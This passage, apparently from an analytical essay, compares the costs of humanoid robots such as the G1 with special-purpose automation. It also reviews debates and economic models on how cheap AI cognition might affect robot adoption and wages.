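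Li and colleagues argue that automation may stop at 90% because each further improvement in accuracy tends to cost more than the last, so a company often saves most by letting a person handle the difficult cases. Cutting errors from 10% to 1% would take about 2,150 times as much data under the scaling law described earlier, with b at 0.3. For tasks that involve looking at images, Li and colleagues used their model to estimate that individual companies could profitably automate work that accounts for about 11% of the pay, mostly by automating tasks in part. This percentage may not apply to robots, whose bodies add other limits, but robot makers also face rising costs as they try to remove the last errors.

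Legs and extra joints also add to the upkeep. Lee notes that a robot that returned to the factory every week for one worn elbow motor would not be worth using, however cheap it was to build. Jacobs reports that Kaan Dogrusoz, whose company Weave Robotics makes laundry-folding robots, compares two-legged humanoids to Apple's Newton. The Newton was a 1990s pocket computer that failed commercially about a decade before smartphones succeeded with much the same idea. The comparison suggests that humanoids are early rather than mistaken, although Dogrusoz sells a simpler alternative.

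### How often the work has to change

A special-purpose machine loses its advantage if the job keeps changing. Fang and colleagues report that retooling, reprogramming and recalibrating conventional automation can take days to weeks. They calculate the smallest batch worth producing as

minimum batch = (fixed cost + switching cost) / (price − variable cost per item)

If each item sells for $2 more than its variable cost and switching the line costs $20,000, a factory needs a batch of at least 10,000 items to break even, ignoring other fixed costs. A robot that can learn the new job for $1,000 cuts the minimum to 500. But a slow robot raises the variable cost, and if that reduces the margin on each item from $2 to 10 cents, the minimum is back at 10,000.

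A warehouse can compare the two kinds of machine over a year. The flexible robot is cheaper if

n > H × (f − s) / (K − k)

where n is the number of changes a year and H is the hours of human work to be done. An hour of that work costs f with the flexible robot and s with the special-purpose machine, and each change costs K with the special-purpose machine and k with the flexible robot.

Suppose the warehouse needs 4,000 hours of human work a year at one transfer point. At half human speed, the G1 costs about $18.60 an hour more than the special-purpose machine, or $74,000 a year. If each change to the line costs $20,000 with the machine and $1,000 with the G1, the G1 saves $19,000 per change, so it breaks even if the line changes about four times a year. The table shows how often the work would have to change for the two to cost the same, assuming $1,000 to retrain the G1 each time.

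| Cost of each change to the special-purpose machine | G1 at half human speed | G1 at full human speed |
|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | Every 3 weeks | Every 10 weeks |
| $20,000 | Every 3 months | Every 11 months |
| $100,000 | Every 16 months | Every 5 years |

A typical warehouse that moves the same totes along the same route for years should choose the special-purpose machine. One that rebuilds its layout every year might do better with the G1, especially if it gets faster. The wheeled robot costs about the same per hour as the G1, so the calculation supports flexible robots in general but gives no reason to prefer one with legs.

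People are more flexible still, and at $30 an hour they cost only $3 more than a G1 doing the same work at half human speed. At 30% of human speed, the G1 costs $45, which is more than a person however often the line changes. A humanoid is therefore worth using only for work that changes too often for a fixed machine, but that it can relearn cheaply and do at about half a person's speed or better.

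### If human-level cognition became cheap

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, argues that an AI able to do every job people now do remotely could also operate robots. Such an AI would already need real-time control, spatial reasoning and physical prediction for jobs like animation and mechanical engineering. Binder thinks hardware is not the main obstacle, because an AI with enough patience could do a lot with crude hands. People have handled radioactive material through remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and amputees have farmed and welded with simple two-pronged hooks that have no sense of touch.

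He calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock could pay for itself in six weeks if it replaced a worker who costs $30 an hour. The arithmetic is right, since the robot's price equals 1,000 hours of the worker's pay, and 1,000 hours is about six weeks. But it leaves out installation, maintenance and supervision, and assumes the robot never stops and works as fast as a person. A $30,000 robot with the half-speed G1's working hours and other costs would take about 1.8 years to pay for itself, almost its whole assumed life.

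Cheap cognition would remove some of these costs, but it would also help the humanoid's competitors. In the tote job, computing and supervision account for only $2.90 of the G1's $13.48 per working hour. Without them, the half-speed G1 would still cost about $21 for an hour's worth of human work. AI engineers could design and program special-purpose machines more cheaply, which would reduce the $80 of Kelkar's $100 that isn't spent on the machine. Binder himself expects robots to take many forms, including self-driving cranes and arms with tools fixed directly to them, and sees no need for most to look human.

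The cost of the repair job could fall much more, but only if better thinking also made the robot faster. Removing the costs of training, computing and remote help would reduce the cost of a two-hour visit from $191 to about $140. If the robot also worked as fast as a person and never needed a human to finish the job, the visit would cost about $84, less than the travelling repairer's $100. The caretaker with an earpiece, who is already in the building, would still be cheaper, at $45 once the advice was free.

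### Bodies or brains

Cotra and Lee disagree about whether better thinking would be enough, though their debate concerns a much more distant goal, AI that could maintain itself and keep growing even if every person died. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee puts the chance within 20 years below 10%, and his median estimate is 50 years.

Cotra thinks cognition limits humanoids more than their bodies do, and that the same was true of self-driving cars. Companies already make humanoids by the thousand, so an AI that could use them well would have plenty of bodies to control. She expects robots to learn many physical tasks at around the same time, much as language models learned programming, conversation and essay writing together from broad training. If a task needs knowledge that nobody has written down, the AI could train on the task directly or learn by trial and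 error.

Lee thinks the body will take longer. He doubts that current robot hands come close to human ones, and he gives equal weight to energy use, reliability and repair costs. His main example is Starship, whose small wheeled robots deliver meals along pavements. They seemed to work well when he saw them about six years before the debate, and the company has since grown a lot, but they are still not everywhere. This is good evidence that a working robot can take years to spread, but weaker evidence for his claim about the body, since these robots have no hands and Lee isn't sure why the company didn't grow faster.

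A buyer could test the two explanations by letting a skilled repairer control the robot remotely. If the repairer can't free a valve with the robot's hands, a better model probably won't manage it. If the repairer succeeds where the model fails, the hands are good enough and the model needs more training. Binder's examples of remote manipulation involve machines designed for surgery or for handling radioactive material, so the test would also show whether those examples apply to an affordable humanoid.

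The evidence on the tote job favours Lee, because the job takes little thought and the G1 overheats after 10 to 15 minutes. Hardware and intelligence both matter for the repair job. Artificial Analysis's simulation supports Cotra, because even the best language models rarely managed the dishwasher there, although the motors couldn't overheat or wear out. But because it left out wear, the simulation can't show whether real hands would survive months of turning valves.

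Both would watch the number of humanoids, their cost and the quality of their hands. Lee says a rapid rise in the number of humanoids would suggest he was wrong, even if they weren't very good. If robotics advanced quickly but companies built few humanoids, he would take that as a sign that people were still essential to the work. Sales have risen fast since 2024, but sales to researchers and performers are poor evidence on this point.

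### Which robots might come first

People could do the physical work while robots improve. Lee expects AI-directed human labour to become possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people do at a reasonable cost. Cotra suggests that thousands of people, alongside millions of robots, might be enough for an AI-run economy. Lee thinks it would take far more people, because the remaining tasks are spread around the world. For example, if a mine in Chile needs a person for 1% of its work, somebody has to be at that mine.

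Davidson and MacAskill of Forethought, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, also put human labour first in their three phases of industrial growth: AI directs human workers, then machines build more of themselves, and finally manufacturing places atoms precisely. If growth follows that sequence, humanoids could come first among the new robots and specialised forms later. The first robots to replace AI-directed workers would use factories and tools made for people, which suits a humanoid. Once robots were building new factories, designers would no longer have to leave room for people and could choose the best shape for each job.

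So far, specialised machines have mostly come before humanoids. Conveyors and welding arms took over the most repetitive tasks long before anyone sold a useful humanoid. It is more plausible that humanoids will come first in the jobs people still do, because specialised machines have been too expensive or too limited for those jobs.

The gains from AI-directed labour depend on how much better the best workers are than average ones. In the online discussion of Forethought's essay *the industrial explosion*, a commenter passes on David Manheim's objection that the essay assumes too small a difference. If the best workers are many times better than average, an AI that helped everyone work like them would raise output far more than the essay estimates. Gains this large seem more likely for diagnosis than for manual work, because an AI can relay an expert's reasoning through an earpiece but can't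 relay skill that takes years of practice.

### What happens to wages

If robots eventually do most physical work, the price of a robot-hour will affect what people earn. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, models an economy in which computers can do all valuable work, controlling machines where the work is physical. The amount of any task that gets done is

X = L + Q / α

where L is human work, Q is the computation used on the task, and α is the computation needed to replace one unit of human work. For physical tasks, Restrepo treats Q as a bundle of computation and energy.

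He distinguishes bottleneck work, which has to expand or become extremely valuable for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which does not. His examples of bottlenecks include logistics, sheltering people and maintaining infrastructure, so moving totes and repairing heating probably count. If computation grows without limit, the economy eventually automates every bottleneck. Otherwise, the remaining human work would hold back growth even as the economy produced more and more of everything else.

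People could still find jobs, but employers would not pay them more than it cost to replace them. If a robot could do an hour's worth of tote work for $27, a warehouse would have little reason to keep paying a person $30. Restrepo finds that average wages would be higher than before AI could do all work, but they would stop rising with output. Labour's share of total income would therefore fall towards zero.

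Bara changes this result by adding Moravec's paradox to the model. People keep doing some of an essential physical task if

α_p × L > Q_max

where α_p is the computation needed to replace an hour of that work, L is the number of human hours the economy needs in a year, and Q_max is the most computation it will ever have in a year. If α_p is 10²¹ operations and Q_max is 10³³, computers can replace at most 10¹² hours a year, the work of 500 million full-time workers. People have to do any work beyond that.

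In a more extreme case, no amount of computation can replace people at an essential physical task. Bara represents output as

Y = A × C^(1−β) × P^β

where C is mental work done by computers, P is physical work done by people, A is productivity and β is the importance of physical work. Labour's share of income then settles at β instead of zero. If β is 0.5 and computation grows by 22% a year with a fixed workforce and no other gains in productivity, output and wages both grow by about 10.5% a year. After 20 years, wages would be 7.4 times as high. In Restrepo's model, output would eventually grow by the full 22%, but wages would level off.

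Any physical task can probably be automated eventually, since human bodies already do the work with modest amounts of energy. Automation probably requires a large but finite amount of computation, which would protect wages only until there is enough computing capacity. Bara's estimate that this will take about 92 years is unreliable, because he gives the world's AI computing capacity as 10²² operations per second but then uses the same number as the total operations for a whole year. Correcting this cuts the estimate to about six years, but his example includes only about 500,000 workers. With a billion physical workers, the corrected estimate would be about 44 years.

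The limited supply of robots could also protect wages. Jacobs cites a forecast from FEV Consulting of about one million humanoids at work worldwide by 2035. If each did 1,200 hours' worth of human work a year, as the half-speed G1 does, they would replace about 600,000 full-time workers. That is too few to hold down wages across a large economy, though it could affect warehouse workers in one region.

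Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, raise other doubts about Restrepo's model. Scarce materials such as rare earths could limit growth even with unlimited computation, a particular concern for robots because their motors need rare-earth magnets. The change could also be slow. They cite a study of tasks that computer vision can already do, which estimated that people would remain the cheaper option for many of these tasks for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year.

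They are also less confident than Restrepo that workers will gain. In the past, wages have tended to fall when automation took over the most expert part of a job. Software that diagnoses heating faults would do this to repairers by letting a $30-an-hour caretaker do some of the work of a $50-an-hour repairer. Repairers' pay could therefore fall well before any robot can free a seized valve.
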